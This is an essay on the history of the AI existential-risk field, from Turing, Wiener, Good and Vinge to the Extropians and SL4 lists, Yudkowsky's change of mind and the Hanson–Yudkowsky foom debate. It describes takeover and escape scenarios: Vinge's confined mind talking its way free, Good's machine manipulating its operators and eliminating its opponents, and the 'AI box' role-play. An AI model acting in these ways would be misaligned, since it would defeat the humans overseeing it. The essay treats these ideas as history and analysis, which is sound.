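# When researchers became concerned about advanced AI: the origins of the AI risk field

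## What the concern is, and what it means to date it

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. A few scientists raised this possibility from about 1950. From 2000, small groups began to organise around it, first in a non-profit institute and on internet forums, and later in universities, AI companies and charitable foundations. By 2023 governments had taken it up. The AI risk field consists of the people and organisations that study this risk or try to reduce it. People who have written its history disagree about when it began and who began it. They disagree partly about events, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because "became concerned" can mean several things.

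### The concern in plain terms

The concern is that a machine may pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and that if it is much more capable than they are, they may be unable to stop or correct it. The concern requires both the unintended goal and the greater capability, because people can switch off a weak machine that has bad instructions and would welcome a powerful one that does what they want.

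The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a small-scale example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and the unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme example in *Existential Risks* (2002). Someone asks a vastly intelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Both machines cause harm without malfunctioning or intending to.

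Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, compress the arguments that people had made by 2014 into three steps:

1. AI will advance in a sudden jump, producing a generally capable, goal-directed system able to dominate the rest of the world.
2. Almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe, because gathering resources and preventing interference help with almost any goal.
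3. So unless its designers take great care, building it leads to catastrophe.

Researchers have since disputed the premises. Paul Christiano objected to the sudden jump because slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. Ben Garfinkel objected to drawing conclusions about the AI people will actually build from a claim about "almost any goal". Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but nobody expects airliners to fly that way, because designers choose to keep them all closed. Burden and colleagues think the case survives both objections. They point to scenarios in which AI improves gradually and people still lose control, so the case doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Garfinkel's objection looks harder to answer because it depends on whether designers will notice bad behaviour in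 time to select against it, and Burden and colleagues call the evidence on that unclear.

The concern is broader than any one version of the argument. People who expect humanity to lose control gradually, over several decades, share it with people who expect a takeover within days. A person can also hold it without thinking disaster is likely. The most rigorous evaluation that Burden and colleagues knew of put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, which a person can reasonably find alarming.

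### Five terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. The term is vague, and some researchers now prefer "transformative AI", which classifies a system by its effects on the world instead of its level of intelligence.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every domain, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. Under this definition, it could be a computer, a network or living tissue. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify because, although they can do much that no individual can, they do worse than one human brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time.

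The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about how the first might lead quickly to the second. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

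Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under the second part of this definition, a world in which people lived on comfortably under machines they could never overrule might well qualify, but a conventional world war, however horrible, would not, because humanity could eventually recover.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its designers, its users or humanity intend. The term does not specify whose values those are. Under Burden and colleagues' definition, a system that faithfully served one person or institution would count as aligned.

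### Four dates in one life

A scientist's concern about AI can be dated in at least four ways. The date of exposure is when they first encountered the argument that AI could be an existential risk. The date of conviction is when they first believed the risk was serious. The date of public statement is when they first said so in a dated public document or talk. The date of entry is when they first worked on the problem, paid or unpaid.

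Marta is an invented computer scientist. As a student in 1999, she reads an exchange about runaway machine intelligence on a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to surpass human biological limits. She finds it entertaining and forgets it. In 2012, neural networks get much better at recognising images. She goes back to the argument and within a few months she believes it. She keeps this to herself because she is up for promotion and her colleagues regard the subject as science fiction. In 2015 she signs an open letter about the risk. In 2018 she leaves her post for a foundation-funded research job, working out how to keep AI systems under human control.

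Marta first encountered the argument in 1999 and entered the field nineteen years later, in 2018. Which date matters depends on the question. The year 1999 helps to show how far the argument had spread by then, while 2012 is more useful for studying what persuades people. A study of how the subject became respectable should use 2015, because her colleagues could not have known her view before then. The effort gained a worker only in 2018. Her life could also support several rival histories of the field. A historian of internet communities could accurately cite the mailing list, a historian of AI laboratories the leap in image recognition, and a historian of philanthropy the foundation's grant.

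The dates can come in a different order from Marta's. Exposure comes first by definition, and a person who works out the argument alone is exposed to it on the day they think of it. A sincere public statement has to come after conviction, whether by a day or by decades. But a person can enter the field before conviction, for example by taking a job for the mathematics and becoming concerned later.

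They also differ in how easy they are to establish. A public statement has a date, and entry usually leaves a record, such as a job title, a grant or a paper. The evidence for exposure and conviction is mostly memory, which people often write down many years later, when they know how events turned out. A statement shows only the latest date by which a person can have been convinced, and using it to date Marta's conviction would give a date three years too late. The absence of a statement is even worse evidence of what a person believed. Judging by the public record, Marta would have seemed unconcerned before 2015.

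### When does a field begin?

A fifth question is when the field began, and the dates when individual researchers became concerned can't settle it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines a field as any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject. Cohesion is a matter of degree, so the starting date depends on what one accepts as a sign of cohesion.

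One can date the concern by when its ideas first appeared. Luke Muehlhauser's chronology of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins with an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler that urged people to destroy every machine, and it includes plays and novels as well as scientific papers.

If we date the concern by the founding of organisations, it began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. But the institute set out to build a benevolent AI. It turned to the dangers of other people's AI only later, and Burden and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when. An organisation's founding year therefore need not be the year it took up the concern. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, also misdate the institute's founding to 2005.

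Beard and Torres date the start of the research literature to 2002, the year of Bostrom's paper on existential risks. But they cover all such risks, including nuclear war and asteroids, so their date applies to a unified literature on human extinction rather than to one on AI. Burden and colleagues, who write only about AI, describe formal reasoning from the 2000s and a growing body of experiments after 2014.

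Using paid research jobs to date the concern gives a still later date, which depends on whether we count from the first salaried researcher, the first ten, or the point when there were enough jobs for a young person to plan a career in the field.

The date also depends on what counts as "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on this, and argue that the label should cover all work on preventing harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy. A history of AI safety in their sense would have to include founders other than those who worried about human extinction.

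### A short timeline

Most of these dates follow the online *Timeline of AI safety*. The archive of King's College, Cambridge, dates Alan Turing's lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* only to about 1951.

- 1951: Alan Turing tells an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control at some stage.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener warns in the journal *Science* about machines with the wrong purpose.
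- 1965: I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- 2002: Nick Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2006: The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog *Overcoming Bias*.
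- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found the AI laboratory OpenAI.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes AI safety a focus area.
- 2023: Twenty-eight countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

### Five accounts of the beginning

People who tell this history start it in one of five places. Some start with the founders of computing, and hold that Turing, Wiener and Good already had the essential worry decades before anyone organised around it. Others start with online communities, where people around the world first discussed the worry continuously and began working on it together. A third group starts with universities, where scholars turned loose speculation into definitions and arguments that others could criticise. Defenders of the companies and laboratories say the field became real when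 people building powerful AI systems began to study the danger in those systems. Others credit donors, whose money and organised recruitment turned the concern of a handful of people into a profession.

These accounts differ partly in what they count, so two people can agree about every event and still give dates fifty years apart. Few people hold only one account. Burden and colleagues, for example, describe speculation maturing into an academic discipline, which is the account centred on universities. Yet one of the two thinkers they treat as central in the 2000s is Yudkowsky, who worked outside academia.

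The same episode can also support more than one account of the field's origins. In August 1998 Bostrom posted an FAQ defining superintelligence to the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum. A journal published his paper on the subject the same year. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, his institute at Oxford opened with a small part of a private gift of more than £70 million, so the field's best-known university institution was also created with a donor's money.

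Once everyone has said what they are counting, two factual disputes remain. One is about what persuaded people. The reasoning was available to anyone who read Good in the 1960s, and if it was enough, people should have become convinced after reading or talking about it. If they needed to see AI systems do things they had not expected, many should have become convinced soon after breakthroughs such as the one in 2012.

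The other dispute is whether the concern passed from person to person or whether many people arrived at it alone. Muehlhauser holds that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they spread over many decades. In 2013 Jonah Sinick, writing on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, remarked on the strong overlap between Wiener's 1960 article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. That overlap could come from inheritance through intermediaries or from separate discovery. If separate discovery was common, the field would probably have arisen without any of its supposed founders, but if it was rare, the field depended heavily on a few people and whom they happened to talk to.

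## The view that the founders of computing were already concerned, 1951–1993

This is the easiest of the five accounts to check, because it rests on a few short published texts by Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge. The idea that machines will take over is older than these texts. Turing and Wiener both mention Samuel Butler, whose 1863 essay predicted that machines would one day rule the world. But someone can predict this without being worried about it, so it helps to ask whether each author called a catastrophe possible, whether he thought it likely, and whether he did anything about it.

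### Turing on machines taking control

Turing raised the subject on BBC radio at least twice in 1951. He gave *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* on *The '51 Society*, a Manchester discussion programme. He thought that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass people, and that at some stage they would take control.

In the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing was more anxious and vaguer about dates. He said people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept thinking machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

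In both passages Turing describes harm to human pride and standing, and he does not say that anyone will die. Historians still disagree about how far he was teasing intellectuals who assumed that nothing could outthink them. A permanent loss of control could still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and Turing thought that machines would probably take control if anyone built thinking ones. But he did nothing to prevent it. He ended the second talk by recommending that people try to build a thinking machine, because trying would help them find out how they themselves think.

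### Wiener on the wrong purpose

Wiener was worried about machines even if they never became cleverer than people. His main evidence was a draughts program that learned from its past games and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits. He also concluded that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, which means people might understand the machine too late even if they could understand it in principle.

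Norbert Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because people also need to know in time that they should use it. He compared people without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He argued that if a machine acts too quickly or irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its makers have to get its purpose right before they start it.

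His gravest example was nuclear war, where he thought it quite possible that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch their weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. Researchers today would recognise this as a system trained on a poor substitute for its real goal.

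Wiener called catastrophe possible but gave no probability. He thought machine dominance was coming "nearer and nearer" as machines improved, because nobody can have a servant that is both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He also expected the human brain to remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time.

Wiener worked harder than the other three to warn the public. In 1949 he wrote *The Machine Age*, an article about the coming age of automation, for the *New York Times*, but it never ran, and a scholar found it in an archive in 2012. His book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) won a National Book Award after his death, according to The Marginalian (2019). But he doubted that scientists could hold the technology back. In a text that Radical Notes republished as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that they could only hand their new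 science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where they talked about intelligent machines. He worked on the idea of an intelligence explosion for several years before his 1965 paper on it. In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

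In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

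The version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is much shorter:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. This would set off an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
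5. So people need never invent anything else, provided that the first such machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first premise is a definition and the second is hard to deny. The third doesn't quite follow from them, because a machine could be better than any person at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. The fourth holds only if the designers become cleverer at least as fast as improvements become harder to find. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, though in 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and had said only that the odds were against it.

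The argument also depends on someone being able to build the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good thought was more likely than not to happen before 2000. He expected builders to go past the human level because a machine with ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money. People can produce human brains more cheaply by having children, but he thought doubling the machine's cost would probably buy ultraintelligence.

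Only the proviso in the last step of this argument mentions danger, and it is a strange safeguard. Good assumed that people would have to ask the machine how to control it. But a machine that was not docile could give a false answer, so people would need another way to tell whether it was docile before they could rely on its answer. His argument also leaves out what the machine would be trying to do. Wiener had raised that concern five years earlier, when he warned about purposes that people did not really intend.

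Later writers often dropped the proviso. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, ends its quotation from Good just before the proviso. Readers of the shortened version see the claim that machines will do all future inventing, but not the condition that people must be able to control them.

### What Good thought would happen

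Good was hopeful in his 1965 paper, which he opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat attributes this view to Good's belief that people needed better thinking to save them from nuclear weapons, war and pollution.

Five years later, Good gave the dangers much more attention. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, preferably well-paid older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

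In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) also proposed an association to deal with the dangers. None of the other three came as close to starting a field. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but they had not, as pedrochaves notes in *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article based on Muehlhauser's work.

Good later became much more pessimistic. In 1998, when he received a computing award at the age of 82, he wrote a biographical note that Barrat later obtained. Writing in the third person, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only Good's assistant knew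 it existed.

Good had therefore named human extermination as a possible outcome by 1959, but the earliest known record of him expecting it is from 1998. He may have changed his mind well before he wrote the note. Still, he understood the argument as well as anyone and was hopeful in 1965, so understanding it was not enough to alarm everyone.

### Vinge on losing control

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first wrote about the "Singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, according to his own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He used the term for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. In his 1993 essay he credited Good with the essence of the idea but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any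 more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He named human extinction as one possible result and suggested it might not be the most frightening one.

Vinge also expected attempts to control such machines to fail. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed using them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He argued that a machine with strict enough rules would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He thought laws against building such machines would also fail, because they would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

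Vinge comes closest of the four to the modern concern. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and doubted that anyone could confine it. But he gave no probability of extinction and did not propose research on making AI safe. He recommended work on computer networks and on teams of people and computers, as another and probably easier route to superhuman intelligence. He hoped that people could at least influence the conditions in which the change began.

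### How many separate discoveries?

When a reader questioned whether his timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser gave two main reasons for compiling it. He might have found a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, though he didn't. The history could also discourage hero worship and help people estimate how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently.

The timeline has thirteen dated entries up to 1993. Its best candidate for independent discovery is a pair of works from 1966, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and a work by Cade. Both describe rival nations building superintelligent machines, with one machine or dictatorship ending up in control of the planet. But the dates alone don't rule out the possibility that one or both authors had heard the idea from someone else.

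The four founders of computing certainly did not discover the idea independently. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Vinge quoted Good. Three of the thirteen entries are also by Good. The number of names and dates therefore overstates how often people thought of the idea on their own.

### Were they founders or only forerunners?

The main objection to this account is that a few remarks do not make a field. Burden and colleagues call most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 extremely speculative. The four men spent most of their careers on other things, and none of them started a research programme on the danger or left successors to continue one. Muehlhauser's timeline even omits Wiener's 1960 article, whose overlap with LessWrong's discussions had struck Sinick.

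Defenders of this view can reply that later entrants took their central argument from these texts. Burden and colleagues themselves say that the early speculation profoundly influenced later thinkers. MIRI quotes Good to introduce the intelligence explosion, Bostrom later developed the same ideas at Oxford, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who became a major donor to the field, came across Good's argument through a blog. This reply works well for Good and Vinge but less well for Wiener, whose warning people seem to have rediscovered more than inherited.

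The account explains why people who began to organise in 2000 already had an argument to organise around, but it does much less to explain why so little happened before then. Obscurity is a poor explanation, since Turing spoke on national radio, Wiener published in *Science*, and *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) told readers of the business magazine *Fortune* that computers were reviving the old fear of man-made devices destroying their makers. Turing may have thought the danger too distant to need action, but Good expected ultraintelligence within his own lifetime.

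Turing, Good, Wiener and Vinge had little reason to start a programme of safety research. Turing wanted to see thinking machines, and in 1965 Good thought humanity needed them. Wiener and Vinge doubted that anyone could hold the technology back.

That still doesn't explain why nobody else started an organisation. Good asked for an association in 1970 but didn't get one. The founders of the Singularity Institute relied on much the same argument about self-improving machines in 2000, so the argument alone cannot explain why an organisation appeared then and not in 1970.

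## The view that the field began in online communities, 1996–2009

When Good called for an association in 1970, he had no easy way to find the few people who might have joined it. By the late 1990s, people with unusual interests could find each other by email. Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins, the internet entrepreneur who funded the Singularity Institute, on a mailing list. People who date the field from online communities think the earlier difficulty of finding each other explains the thirty-year gap. Good's argument had been in print since 1965, but until the lists existed, hardly anyone regularly discussed it with others who might act on it.

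The lists kept archives, so readers can check much of this account against what people wrote at the time. The archives also show that Yudkowsky, the account's central figure, at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible and dismissed warnings about it.

### From the Extropians to SL4

About 2,000 people wrote some 130,000 messages to the Extropians list over roughly eight years. They discussed AI alongside cryonics, Mars, politics and nanotechnology (the idea of building things molecule by molecule). Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson both wrote there. In September 1998 Hanson ran a discussion of Vinge's Singularity, and Vinge replied. The discussion disappointed Hanson, who complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

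Yudkowsky thought that most people could not think coherently about technology too far beyond what they already knew, and he ranked ideas by "shock level". He set up two more specialised lists. The first, in March 1999, was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its invitation, *LIST: Singularitarians*, asked strangers for a sample post or a reason they deserved a place, and warned that some would be refused. The second was SL4, short for Shock Level 4, whose first message dates from 6 February 2000.

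People could join a new list while staying on the old one. In April 2001, Arctic Fox (2001) directed a member of the Extropians list to SL4's archives for discussions of self-improving AI and how the institute should handle the media. When SL4 held its first live chat, the Extropy Institute lent it a server. Yudkowsky (2002) warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again.

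### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts, which the website Read the Sequences reproduces. The posts are recollections, and he is hard on his younger self in them, but several of his messages and plans from the time survive.

Yudkowsky grew up believing in technology. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, a major influence was a book he read at nine, Jerry Pournelle's reply to people who predicted famine and wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced an essay on the Singularity to the Extropians. He said it included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky, 1996). Someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. According to a post on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky thought this was mere denial,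 because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics.

By 1997 he had turned this attitude into an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, no outcome is better than any other, so this possibility cannot affect what anyone should do.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
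4. Finding out is probably too hard for people, so they need a superintelligence to do it.
5. If the superintelligence wiped out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do or nothing was.

The last step assumes that a mind clever enough to discover what is right will also do it. Yudkowsky later saw that he had confused what people mean by "right" with an argument that would compel any possible mind. A machine could know exactly what people call right and have no motive to act on it.

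Bostrom made much the same objection on the list in December 1998, and urged people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. He asked what would happen if people got the values wrong, and imagined an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" that kept people alive forever and forbade them even to relieve their boredom. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead, and gave building in values about a 1% chance of leading to paradise rather than extermination. He already understood how badly a machine might serve carelessly stated values, which is a large part of the modern concern, but he concluded that people should not specify any values.

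Yudkowsky also feared human extinction, but from nanotechnology. In January 1999 he told the list that the most probable killers were "grey goo", meaning runaway nanotechnology, and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology (Yudkowsky 1999). A year later he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. The plan called for a non-profit institute that would start with one or two programmers. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would fund it later. He told supporters to expect accusations of plotting to end humanity, and to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation.

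The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. Its founders were already trying to prevent human extinction, but they saw AI as the remedy.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came that year. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls wondering whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought of Atkins, who was already funding the institute and would presumably rather not die. Yudkowsky did not want him to regret his generosity, so he began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality. He now thinks his reasons hardly mattered and the important thing was that he was thinking in technical detail, for the first time, about what an AI would value.

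This work became *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001), which described the design of a reliably benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. He says in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he considered it a contingency plan at the time, in case his theory of morality was wrong. He still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. The institute launched its own programming language, Flare, in July 2001.

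He also remembers that admitting AI could be dangerous at least made him give up his plan for a vast open-source project. But he gave a different reason in a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the institute's founding. He had come to think that self-improving AI might take fewer resources than he had expected, so a small private team could build it. He did not mention danger in the note, so he may be attributing the decision to a worry he only had later.

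### "I knew I had to stop"

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. It involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thinking. He already had two other examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and with the third he saw that they all narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

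This mattered because Yudkowsky had been picturing AI as a machine with goals, and it is easy to imagine such a machine reflecting on its goals and even realising that its programmers meant something else. Nobody expects natural selection to do that. He looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

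In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he dates this realisation to late 2002 and says he then decided not to start building an AI until he knew that it was safe. He had previously argued that any delay would let more careless projects win. He now thought that even the best project in the world could kill everyone, despite being more careful than its rivals. He says it was difficult to admit that he was not ready to write code, because people in his field respected those who had code or at least claimed to be ready to write it.

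The date is less certain than this post suggests. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of events, or even the year, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. A summary that he and Ruby edited for LessWrong puts the final realisation in 2003, while a commenter on his blog remembered most of it happening about a year earlier than he did. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that the institute cancelled Flare in 2003, which fits a decision to stop. But in April 2003 he was still telling SL4 that it needed "extremely bright programmers", so he had postponed building an AI without giving up the idea.

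Whichever of these dates is right, he founded the organisation before he was fully convinced of the danger. He had encountered the argument by December 1998 and was working on Friendly AI in 2000, but he probably wasn't convinced until 2002 or 2003. His view changed gradually, as he admitted first a 10% and then a 20% chance that he had been wrong. Someone who counts that as taking the risk seriously could choose 2001.

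The institute's purpose changed even more slowly. According to Timelines, it told the American tax authorities for the years 2000 to 2006 that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it added the aim of fostering a research community, and in 2010 it said it wanted to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technologies. It did not describe its purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact until 2013, after it had changed its name to MIRI. It then said it would build such a system itself only "as necessary".

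### Safe or dangerous by default?

Gordon Worley joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s and followed the discussion to SL4. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, he says that AGI was the biggest subject there, and that an important question was whether it would be safe or dangerous if nobody took special care. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, which eventually persuaded Worley but never persuaded some other members. Worley admits that his memory of the order of events is hazy. Yudkowsky probably wasn't arguing this when SL4 opened in February 2000, so the exchanges Worley remembers more likely date from 2001 or later.

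Members also used role-play to test whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. In the "AI box" games, Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk a volunteer gatekeeper into releasing him. He played five games, and the gatekeepers let him out in the first three but not in the last two. The games acted out Vinge's point about slow-thinking captors, with an ordinary human as the prisoner. Five volunteers are weak evidence about what a trained guard would do, but the games do count against the claim that nobody would ever open the box.

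Longtime members of these communities still disagree about AI. In January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians list, including Yudkowsky, debated its future online. They had known each other for decades and had heard each other's arguments many times. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides with the optimists, Max More stressed the danger of *not* using AGI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might help. Yudkowsky maintained that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die.

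Worley recalls that many members agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI would be dangerous but were "too stupid to help", which he attributes to not knowing how to think well. After a frustrating exchange with Worley about Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, Yudkowsky wrote a guide to it. In April 2003 he told SL4 that he hoped to write a book on rationality, which might attract the programmers he needed. He then withdrew from the group's live chat, which died down, and Worley remembers a lull.

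### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

This helps explain why the next two sites were mainly about reasoning. Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it at great length. His posts, known as the Sequences, did much of what he had wanted the book to do. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, where other people could post too.

The institute (SIAI) also recruited staff through LessWrong, which it described that year as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many people on its new visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute there. A reader could come to the site with an interest in probability or cognitive biases and come across the argument about AI months later.

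### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two main writers on *Overcoming Bias*, debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would take over the world. Their posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for this rapid self-improvement.

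Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help to make better tools, but the process usually stops quickly. By his count, such improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy no more than three times in history.

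Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that pursued this plan, and in 1968 he showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson thought that if a small group could ever take over the world by improving its own tools, this one should have had a decent chance. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be any different.

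Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was, in the words of a later chapter title, "insufficiently recursive". He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but left their brains the same, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the thing doing the redesigning. He thought such factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. He also expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart and his fellow scientists had, because projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate. An AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could also, he thought, then defend them against other AIs.

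Much of this depends on a quantity that neither of them could measure. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved intelligence to work on itself. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If each gain is a tenth larger than the one before, the total has no limit until something else stops the process. Yudkowsky also wrote in the report that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's idea formally. So in 2008 the two men were mostly arguing about which historical examples resembled AI, and a reader could reasonably have come away undecided.

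Hanson had known the argument for at least ten years. In September 1998 he told the Extropians that progress in AI seemed to need many little insights, rather than the few big wins of Yudkowsky's theory. He had worked as an AI researcher and wrote a paper in 1998 on economic growth with machine intelligence, so he took the subject seriously. But he rejected the idea of a *local* explosion, in which one small project overtakes everyone else. He still rejected it in 2014, in a post that the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes.

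If many competitors advance together, as Hanson expected, much less depends on whether one particular AI is Friendly. He advised anyone worried about a single winner to promote whatever keeps competitors close together, such as shared standards and leaks of information. Years of contact with the community did not persuade him of its central argument.

### Jaan Tallinn reads the blog

Tallinn, the Skype engineer, read *Overcoming Bias*. In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), he said he was most persuaded by Good's old idea of recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had explained very clearly. Hanson found this same step hard to believe.

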